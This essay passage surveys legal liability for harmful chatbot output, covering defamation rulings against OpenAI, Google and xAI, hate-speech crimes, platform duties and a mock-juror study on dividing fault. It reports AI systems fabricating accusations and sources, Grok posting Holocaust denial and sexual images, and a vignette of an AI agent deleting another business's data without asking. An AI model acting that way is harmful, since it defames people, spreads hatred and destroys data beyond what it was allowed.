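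The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that Megan Garcia, in her lawsuit over her son's death, argued that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human intention to communicate. She relied partly on an old case in which an appeal court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free-speech rights.

The digital-rights group EFF replied that a chatbot's output can reflect the choices of its makers and users, and that users have a right to receive it. EFF warned that if the output had no constitutional protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. This is a serious objection to treating the output as nobody's speech, but protected output would still be subject to libel law. Newspapers have the same protection and still pay damages for libel.

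The judge in Garcia's case allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights but declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* explains. The settlement left the question open. It has come up again in the Florida State University case, where a victim's widow argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

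### Why hatred alone is rarely enough in America

Even if a hateful reply is entirely the company's speech, its hatefulness gives nobody a claim in most American cases. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a dead soldier's father could not recover damages from a church that had picketed the funeral with signs attacking gay people, Catholics and the army. The signs caused real distress, but they addressed matters of public concern. Someone whom a chatbot abuses therefore needs a narrower claim:

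| Claim | What the claimant or prosecutor must prove | Difficulty with an emergent reply |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about a particular person, and fault | Slurs and attacks on large groups do not qualify |
| Threat | A serious expression of intent to commit violence, by someone at least reckless about how others would take it | The staff may not know that the reply exists |
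| Harassment | Usually severe or repeated conduct towards a person | One reply may not be enough |
| Discrimination | Unequal treatment in a protected setting, such as a job or a business | A reader who sees an insult has not necessarily lost a job or a service |

*Bouck* shows how narrow discrimination law can be. The plaintiffs sued under California's civil-rights law for businesses, saying that scam advertisements had targeted them because of their race or national origin. The judge rejected the claim because nobody had excluded the plaintiffs from anything. A harassment claim can fit better when a chatbot produces material about one person. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI for harassment over sexual images that she says Grok made of her.

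Defamation law covers the teacher, because the chatbot falsely accused her by name. It does not cover the thousands of other Jewish users who read the post, because a statement about all Jews is not about any one of them in particular. The Supreme Court upheld a state law against group libel in 1952, but its later decisions have left that ruling with little force. American law therefore cannot make a company pay for a chatbot's reply that calls for the expulsion of an entire religious group.

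### The defamation rulings

Four rulings from 2025 and 2026 show how courts apply defamation law, or its German equivalent, to AI output. None concerned hate speech as such.

| Case | What the system said | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI*, Georgia, 19 May 2025 | That a lawsuit accused a radio host of embezzlement | OpenAI won | Judgment without a trial, after both sides had gathered evidence |
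| *Campact v. xAI*, Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | That taxpayers fund a campaign group | Campact won | Interim injunction |
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich, 28 May 2026 | That the publishers were known for dubious practices and linked to subscription traps | The publishers won most of their claims | Interim injunction, open to appeal |
| *Starbuck v. Google*, Delaware, 24 July 2026 | That an activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Google failed to have the case dismissed | Before any evidence |

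Mark Walters lost his defamation suit over ChatGPT's output for reasons that may not apply to many other claimants. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation against Walters. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts that the journalist knew ChatGPT made things up, had seen its warnings, and realised within 90 minutes that the claim was false. The court held that a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the output as fact. It also found that Walters had no evidence of carelessness, and he had admitted suffering no actual damages.

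The ruling on negligence matters most for emergent harm. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make errors. The court replied that this would impose strict liability, making OpenAI liable for any mistake no matter how much care it took. A claimant must therefore identify a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Goldman observes on his blog that the court measured OpenAI against industry practice, which OpenAI largely sets itself.

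The teacher's claim would be stronger. A warning on a chatbot's own website may never reach people who read its replies in a public thread, and her attacker believed the accusation. She is also a private person, so in most states she would have to prove only negligence. Walters, as a public figure, had to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

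That standard is hard to apply to a machine. Adams (2026), in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, explains that a claimant suing an institution must trace the state of mind to the people there who were responsible for the publication. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, listed 22 false statements by Google's AI between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They included accusations of rape and a story that he had shot a man in the leg. He says the AI invented sources for its claims.

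Starbuck had complained to Google on X in 2023 and 2024, and he wrote to its legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements was made. These complaints are his best argument, because they could show that particular people knew the system was producing falsehoods about him and did nothing. But he would need evidence that the letters covered the same falsehoods and reached someone who could correct them. The judge did not have the contents of the letters and held only that such a case was possible.

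His other evidence is much weaker. He says that Google's AI produced admissions that it had shown false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams refused to disregard either admission at this stage, because a Delaware court must accept a claimant's allegations if they are conceivable. But chatbots can make up admissions as easily as they make up crimes, so these are poor evidence of how Google built the system. Google's own records could settle whether the admissions are true.

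The decision also doesn't settle whether AI output can be defamatory. Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion, and Adams took no position. Google's three arguments for dismissal did not include Section 230. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over similar statements and dropped that case.

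The Munich court did decide whose words they were. Google's AI Overviews had answered searches about two publishers by confirming that one was known for dubious business practices, and had linked them to genuinely shady companies. German courts generally require a search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains why the judges refused to extend this rule to AI Overviews:

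- The overview used its own words and structure, whereas a list of results only points to other pages.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of its sources. The first source listed in both overviews did not mention the publishers at all.
- Victims would otherwise have no adequate remedy, because they cannot sue a website for something it never published.

The most important point for the court was that no source had made the harmful claim, which is also what makes such an output emergent. If a claim arises only when a system combines its sources, only the system's operator can be its publisher. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual.

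Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The Georgia court had accepted a similar argument, but the Munich judges replied that casual readers may take a complete answer at face value. They added that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check it. Google could have compared the overview with its own sources, but had not done so even after the publishers complained. The publishers did lose on two statements, including one that neither overview contained.

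A Hamburg court considered a post on X in which Grok claimed that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign group that relies on private donations. The court held that xAI had adopted the statement as its own by presenting it on the @grok account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. It saw no reason for readers to discount a claim because a chatbot made it, and found that Grok's assurance that its statements rest on facts gave them, if anything, more authority. xAI had the burden of proving the claim true but submitted nothing. heise online's *LG Hamburg* notes that only a judgment in the main proceedings could set a precedent.

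The German claimants did better partly because they sought orders to stop publication rather than damages. Under German law, a court can order someone to stop publishing an unlawful statement without finding them at fault, whereas damages normally require fault. Neither ruling therefore establishes that Google or xAI was careless.

German law also lets some victims of group hatred sue where American law would not. In 1979, the Federal Court of Justice held that Holocaust denial violates the personality rights of people of Jewish descent, and allowed a man with a Jewish grandfather to sue. If courts treat a chatbot's words as the company's own, a similar claimant could seek an order against a company whose chatbot denies the Holocaust.

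### Crimes that require intention

Most European hate-speech crimes require intention. A language model has no intention in the criminal-law sense, so a prosecutor has to show that a person had it. When a harmful reply is emergent, the user may have asked a harmless question, and the company's staff may not know that the reply exists.

Intention can cover more than purpose, however. In German criminal law, it is usually enough that a person recognised the offence as a real possibility and accepted it. A manager who reads reports that a chatbot is denying the Holocaust and leaves it running might satisfy this test, though one who tries to stop it probably would not. English law goes further for racial hatred. Under the Public Order Act 1986, someone can commit an offence by using threatening, abusive or insulting words that are likely to stir up racial hatred, even without intending that result.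 But a person who had no such intention and did not realise that the words might be threatening, abusive or insulting has a defence.

In November 2025, Grok posted in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X. In February 2026, it searched the company's French offices. The Next Web reports that Musk has declined to cooperate. To convict a person or a company, prosecutors would have to connect the post to somebody's decision, such as leaving a known fault uncorrected.

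In July 2025, after Grok's replies insulted Turkey's President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values, Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation and a court blocked access to some of the replies. The court could do this without deciding whether anyone had meant to insult the president. The case also illustrates the risk that a government will use laws against offensive output to suppress criticism of itself.

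The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* specifies whose state of mind counts when a bot produces content, though the rule concerns platforms' duties rather than criminal trials. A platform must judge whether it has reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer a defence. For bot content, Part 11 of the Act, *Supplementary and general*, applies this test to the person who "may be assumed to control the bot", or to the actual controller if the platform knows who that is.

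The rule identifies a person but does not establish what that person intended. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* suggests that a platform could infer intention more convincingly for a bot that follows fixed rules than for a less predictable AI. Someone who writes a racist script for a bot presumably means it to say racist things, but someone whose careless prompt leads a language model to say them may not. The same words could therefore be illegal content from the scripted bot and lawful content from the language model, although readers could not tell the difference.

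### Platform duties that do not require intention

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by examining how a company manages risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, these risks include the spread of illegal content, and X is one of the platforms covered. The duty also covers risks from a platform's design and algorithms, and the European Commission can fine a platform that breaches it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

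Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission can ask whether X assessed the risk of letting Grok answer hostile threads, and what X did about it, without having to prove that anyone intended a particular reply. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into how X introduced Grok, after users had it produce sexual images of real people. The Act exempts hosts from liability for users' content, but the Munich ruling implies that a company cannot use that exemption for text its own system wrote.

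The UK's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a similar investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content and to protect users from it, and separate duties to children. The investigation was still open when Ofcom last updated the page on 14 October. Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

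Ofcom cannot investigate xAI's own Grok service in the same way. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* explains that the service falls outside the Act because it has no search function and doesn't let users share content with one another. The same hateful reply could therefore fall within Ofcom's remit on X but not in the Grok app.

Even on X, the Act does not clearly cover Grok's own replies. Its duties about illegal content on social networks concern what users post. According to Bird & Bird's *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?*, a bot that interacts with users' content counts as a user only if the platform does not control it. xAI has owned X since 2025, so @grok may be the platform's own bot. According to Pinsent Masons, Ofcom says it treats AI-generated content shared on social networks like any other content. That clearly covers a hateful reply from Grok that a user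 reposts, but it less clearly covers the original reply.

On 26 March 2026, the Amsterdam District Court ordered X and xAI to immediately stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people living in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). A support centre for victims of online abuse had brought the case. Users had asked for those images, so a developer could block a recognisable type of request. An order to stop emergent hate speech would be harder to obey, because the request that triggers it may look harmless.

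Risk duties also do little for an individual victim. A fine goes to the state, and a platform that manages its risks properly can still publish a hateful reply. These duties are most useful for requiring tests and filters before anyone has a claim.

### Three proposals for the missing state of mind

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that AI companies should not have blanket immunity for generated speech. They examined the kinds of harmful output that testers often provoke, including false accusations, and found that how Section 230 and liability rules apply depends on a system's technical details. They urge courts to consider which designs court rulings would encourage. For example, a rule that protected exact quotation but not summaries might lead companies to build chatbots that copy hateful web pages word for word.

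The main objection to the technical approach is its cost, because a court that examines the design of each system needs experts. Walters lost partly because he did not challenge OpenAI's experts. A simpler rule, such as the Munich court's view that generated text is the operator's own, gives victims a clearer claim, but it could also make a company answer for a sentence that a user dictated. The technical approach is therefore better at separating the company's contribution from the user's, though it is harder on claimants with little money.

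In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ayres and Balkin accept that AI programs lack intentions and propose that the law instead hold the people and companies that design and use them to objective standards, such as reasonable care. The law already does something similar when it holds an employer liable for an employee's actions. For a chatbot, a court would ask whether the company took reasonable precautions against defamatory replies, regardless of anyone's state of mind.

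Ayres and Balkin's reasonable-care standard works well for the teacher, a private person who needs to prove only negligence. The objection is that American constitutional law requires proof of a mental state for some kinds of speech, and courts cannot replace that requirement with reasonable care. A public figure like Starbuck must prove actual malice. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court likewise held that a prosecutor in a threats case must prove at least recklessness. The standard could still apply to a company's decision to release a system without safeguards, but the company would argue that penalizing that decision penalizes the speech.

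Mukherjee and Chang would keep the mental states but use the system's behaviour as a proxy for them. Under their "operational agency" framework, a court would treat a system's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intention and its predictions as a proxy for foresight. Both would be evidence about the developers, deployers and users whose choices shaped the system, and the AI would not become a legal person. If replays showed that a chatbot steered unrelated conversations towards attacks on Jews, a court could ask who had given it that tendency.

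An emergent tendency may match nobody's intention. GPT-4o trained on insecure code would give malicious advice in replays, but a developer might have trained it on that code by mistake. It would then be wrong to treat the model's apparent aim as evidence of the developer's, and in a criminal case a court could convict someone based on a state of mind they never had. The proxy for foresight has a similar weakness, because a model can assign a high probability to a hateful word that nobody at the company expected. The framework is safer for deciding which people and records to investigate than for proving what those people intended.

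## How the loss is divided among several parties

Several parties can be liable for the same harmful output, and some of them may have no money. For example, the man who broke the teacher's arm may own nothing, while the company whose chatbot accused her could easily pay the whole award. How much she receives then depends on how the law divides the loss.

### Who pays under each rule

Suppose a victim loses $100,000. A jury finds the victim 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent, and a poor defendant, who can pay nothing, 98 per cent.

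American states have two main ways of treating the victim's own fault. Under comparative negligence, the court subtracts the victim's share, which leaves an award of $99,000. A few states, such as Maryland and Virginia, still use contributory negligence, which gives nothing to a victim with any share of the fault.

States also differ on how to divide liability among several defendants. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover the whole award from any one of them.

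| Rules | Award | Rich defendant pays | Poor defendant pays | Loss left with the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative negligence and proportionate liability | $99,000 | $1,000 | $0 of the $98,000 owed | $99,000 |
| Comparative negligence and joint and several liability | $99,000 | $99,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Contributory negligence with either rule for defendants | $0 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 |

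A defendant who pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others, but here the rich defendant would have to claim $98,000 from someone who has nothing. Joint and several liability therefore makes the other wrongdoers bear the risk that one of them can't pay, while proportionate liability leaves that risk with the victim. Critics of joint and several liability object that a defendant can end up paying 99 times its share of the fault. Defenders reply that the victim has even less reason to pay for the poor defendant's conduct.

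Many states compromise by setting thresholds. Some bar recovery only if the victim's share of the fault is at least 50 per cent, and some apply joint and several liability only to a defendant whose share is at least 51 per cent. In a state with both thresholds, the victim in this example would receive $1,000, because the only defendant above 51 per cent has no money.

The teacher's attacker acted deliberately, which can change how the loss is divided. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, recommends that a party who carelessly failed to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate harm also be liable for the wrongdoer's share of the loss. State laws vary on this.

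### Blame that falls on the machine

A jury can't assign a share of the fault to a chatbot, because a chatbot is not a legal person. Jurors may blame it anyway, but their verdict must then assign that blame to another party. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which parties receive it, using 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each participant judged two of four invented cases, each involving a $100,000 loss. In one, an editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which memorised it and revealed passages to other users. In another, an AI system told to fix a slow website deleted a different business's data.

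Participants in the experiment first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then divided it again after learning that the system could not legally be at fault. Finally, they learned some of the rules above and repeated the task, with a calculator showing what each party would pay.

In the first phase, 190 participants passed the comprehension checks for both cases, and 69 of them (36 per cent) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. One participant assigned it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data without asking, and would not blame the company separately because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another assigned the AI system a smaller share than the company in the novel case because "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

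Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for blame that moves from the AI system to anyone other than its deployer. Three participants began with the same division in the case of the leaked novel, then made different choices once the AI system was no longer an option:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 1, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
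| Participant 2, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant 3, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Participant 1 moved the AI system's whole share to the deployer, so the other two parties' shares did not change. Participant 2 enlarged all three remaining shares in proportion, which raised the victim's from 10 per cent to 10 / 85, or about 12 per cent. Participant 3 blamed the deployer less than before and the other two parties much more.

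The amount of leakage depends on where the AI system's share ought to go. The absolute measure is based on the view that the deployer should take all of it, as an employer answers for an employee. By this measure, blame leaked in 71 of the 97 cases in which a participant had blamed the AI system (73 per cent). The proportional measure includes only shifts beyond what participant 2 did. On that basis, blame leaked in 26 of 95 cases (27 per cent), after excluding two in which the AI system had received all the blame. The lower figure is better evidence that people turn against victims and users, since participant 2 did not favour the deployer. American courts also commonly use proportional division when one wrongdoer can't pay.

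Leakage can cost a victim a lot of money. Suppose the user in the table has no money and comparative negligence applies. Under proportionate liability, the victim receives $55,000 if blame is divided as participant 1 divided it, and $30,000 if it is divided as participant 3 did. Under joint and several liability, the victim receives $90,000 and $75,000. Joint and several liability makes up for the blame that moved to the user, but not for the 15 points that moved to the victim.

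Nguyen and colleagues propose a narrow exception for states that use proportionate liability. Parties would be jointly and severally liable if they deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single indivisible injury. Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic pollution, and the EU's new product-liability directive makes companies jointly and severally liable when more than one is liable for the same damage. The exception might discourage small companies from offering AI products, but the researchers accept this in return for stronger incentives to prevent harm.

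The third phase suggests that few jurors would invent fault for an innocent company so that the victim got paid. Participants who learned about joint and several liability made 68 judgments, and in 58 of them the deployer had no fault in the second phase. Adding 1 per cent would have made the deployer liable for the whole award, but participants added any fault in only two of those 58. The threshold rules produced a few suspicious changes, such as a victim's share that fell from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to avoid a bar on compensation. However, nobody told participants which parties could pay, so they had less temptation to shift fault than a juror who guesses that the user is poor.

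The study has other limits. All the participants had a university degree, and they worked alone online, without lawyers or other jurors to argue with. Offering the AI system as an option may have encouraged people to blame it. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still an option, so some of the apparent leakage may come from people who changed their minds. None of the cases involved hate speech, which might make jurors angrier with the company.

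An earlier experiment, by Daniel Shank and Alyssa DeSanti in 2018, used vignettes based on real AI failures. Nguyen and colleagues report that when a vignette described a moral violation, people attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, programmers or users behind it. Both experiments suggest that people readily blame the machine. But Shank and DeSanti measured how wrong people thought each party was, whereas the mock jurors had to divide 100 per cent among the parties. Only the newer study shows who loses when the law does not allow the machine to be assigned a share.

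### Four criteria for dividing fault

Jurors need some basis for their percentages. The table applies four possible criteria to the teacher's case, assuming that the user asked a harmless question:

| Criterion | Developer | Deployer | User | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | Trained a model that could write the accusation | Connected it to hostile threads without a filter | Asked the question | Had a name that the chatbot could use |
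| Control | Over the model, but little over its use | Over the instructions, filter and publication | Over one prompt | None |
| Ability to prevent the harm | Could test the model and warn deployers | Could filter replies or avoid hostile threads | Very little | None that the law could reasonably expect |
| Ability to pay | Usually high | Ranges from very low to very high | Usually low | Not a reason to leave her with the loss |

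Shapley shares measure causal contribution, which by itself is a poor guide to dividing the loss, because the user's question may have been as necessary to the post as the missing filter.

Dividing the loss by control seems fairer, but Kolt (2025) warns in *Governing AI Agents* that a company could then reduce its liability by supervising its AI agent less. Dividing it by culpability has a similar problem, because the people behind an agent can use its autonomy as an excuse. The American law of agency, which covers people who act on someone else's behalf, partly avoids this. It also makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, so failing to exercise control can itself be a fault.

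Kolt prefers to ask who could have prevented the harm beforehand and who has the resources to put it right afterwards. A court could look at who had the safety test results, who could change the system's design or operation, and who had the money and technical staff to act. In the teacher's case, most of the loss would fall on the deployer, and some on the developer if it knew of a weakness and didn't warn anyone. Kolt wrote about agents that carry out long tasks, but his reasoning applies to chatbots too, because the deployer can usually see the instructions, the filter and the threads together.

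Ability to prevent harm is the stronger of his two criteria. Using it gives each party a reason to take precautions and protects a user who could not have known what a harmless question would trigger. It also limits the moral crumple zone, in which the person nearest to a failure takes the blame. The criterion will sometimes count against a victim, such as the business owner in the experiment's data-loss case, who had ignored two emails recommending backups. A teacher could avoid some online accusations by removing her name from the internet, but no court would call her careless for leaving it there.

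Ability to pay is harder to defend as a measure of fault, because wealth doesn't make anyone more careless. American courts generally keep evidence of a defendant's wealth from jurors who are deciding fault. If liability followed wealth, a company could also reduce its share by running its chatbot through a subsidiary with almost no assets. Ability to pay makes more sense after a jury has found the wrongdoers, when it can help decide which of them should cover a share that another can't pay, roughly as joint and several liability does.

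### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Few laws specify how an AI developer and a deployer should share fault. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved in May 2026, does so for decisions made from 1 January 2027. When someone sues over unlawful discrimination in a covered decision, the court must allocate relative fault between developers and deployers, but the Act gives no formula for doing so. The Act does not create joint and several liability, but leaves it in place where existing law permits it.

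A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or otherwise provided for, and the system materially influenced the decision. Suppose a company sells software for ranking job applicants, and an employer adds an instruction to prefer people who would "fit in". If the software and the instruction together cause Muslim applicants to be rejected, a court would compare the developer's testing with the employer's instruction. If the employer had instead ranked applicants with a tool meant for sorting customer complaints, the developer would not be liable under this rule.

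The rule would not help the teacher, because it covers discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, education, housing, loans, insurance and health care, and a hateful post isn't such a decision. The Act exempts general chat tools from its definition of decision-making technology if nobody markets or configures them for these decisions and their terms of use forbid it. A supplier whose component ends up in a covered system without its knowledge does not count as a developer. This protects the supplier from liability for that system, but leaves fewer parties to share the loss when several components together cause harm.

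### Contracts and insurance

The party that a court orders to pay may not be the one that finally bears the loss. A developer and a deployer can agree in advance that one will indemnify the other, or cover its losses. If the deployer owes the teacher $90,000 and the developer has agreed to indemnify it, the developer must reimburse the deployer. The contract doesn't reduce the teacher's claim, because she never agreed to it, and the deployer must pay her even if the developer goes bankrupt.

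Nguyen and colleagues expect developers and deployers to negotiate these terms well, since both are likely to be corporations. That is less likely when a small business rents a model from a very large company and has to accept its standard contract. The small business may then carry a risk that only the developer could have reduced. Colorado's Act voids clauses that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discriminatory conduct, with an exception that protects a developer whose system was used in ways the developer had not provided for. The Act expressly allows companies to insure against the same liability.

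An insurer takes on a possible loss in return for a premium and spreads the cost over many customers. In 1944, the California judge Roger Traynor supported strict product liability by arguing that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and pass the cost on to the public. Insurance also helps victims, because a deployer's policy may compensate them even when the deployer has few assets.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose a deployer has a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, and a $20,000 filter would reduce it to 1 in 1,000. The filter lowers the expected loss from $50,000 to $10,000 a year. The deployer has a reason to buy it if the premium falls by a similar amount, but not if every customer pays the same premium. Emergent harm is difficult to price because insurers have little evidence about how often particular combinations fail. Policies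 usually exclude harm that the customer intended, which would not rule out emergent harm because it is by definition unintended, but a policy might exclude harm from AI altogether.

### Blame in both directions over Grok's images

In the disputes over Grok's sexualised images, the company and its accusers are each trying to shift the loss onto someone else. X made Grok's image tools available to all users in December 2025, and people soon used them to undress others in photographs, including children. On 14 July 2026, xAI sued a user in a federal court in Texas for allegedly creating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Elon Musk's xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials* (Maruf, 2026) reports that the company accuses him of breaking its terms of service and exposing it to "significant legal risk". According to *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem,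 Sues a User* (Techdirt, 2026), xAI relies on an indemnity clause in those terms to make him cover the cost of lawsuits by his victims.

Even if xAI wins, the victims can still sue the company because the clause doesn't bind them, and xAI can recover only as much from the man as he can pay.

On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, and related companies under their consumer-protection laws. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that the companies removed standard safeguards and marketed a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity. In its complaint, the state says that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature". Virginia also argues that the company only made the abuse profitable when it limited the image tools to paying users. The state wants $2,500 for each wilful violation and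 any profits the companies made from breaking the law. The company blames "bad actors" and says it tightened its protections promptly.

Both sides could be partly right. Techdirt describes a separate lawsuit alleging that a man used Grok to make more than 7,000 abuse images from a photograph of his stepdaughter, and that he chose Grok because it was less restrictive than other models. If this is true, he is guilty of serious wrongdoing, but the design he exploited is a reason to also blame the company.

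These allegations differ from emergent harm because they describe people who wanted the output or chose to make it possible. If Virginia is right, the company built and advertised a mode for producing nudity, so a court would not need to work out how harmless components had combined. The company denies wanting images of children or of people who had not consented, and a court could find that it was careless about such images but did not intend them.

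Part of Virginia's evidence is closer to an emergent case. According to the complaint, Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" do not necessarily refer to a child. Both might be sensible for a chatbot that only discusses novels, but they are dangerous in one that edits photographs of real people. If the states could prove only that xAI had overlooked the combination of these instructions with image editing, the main issue would be whether it should have tested them together.

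An indemnity clause like xAI's would be much harder to justify when the harmful behaviour is emergent, because it would move the loss to a user who could not have prevented it.
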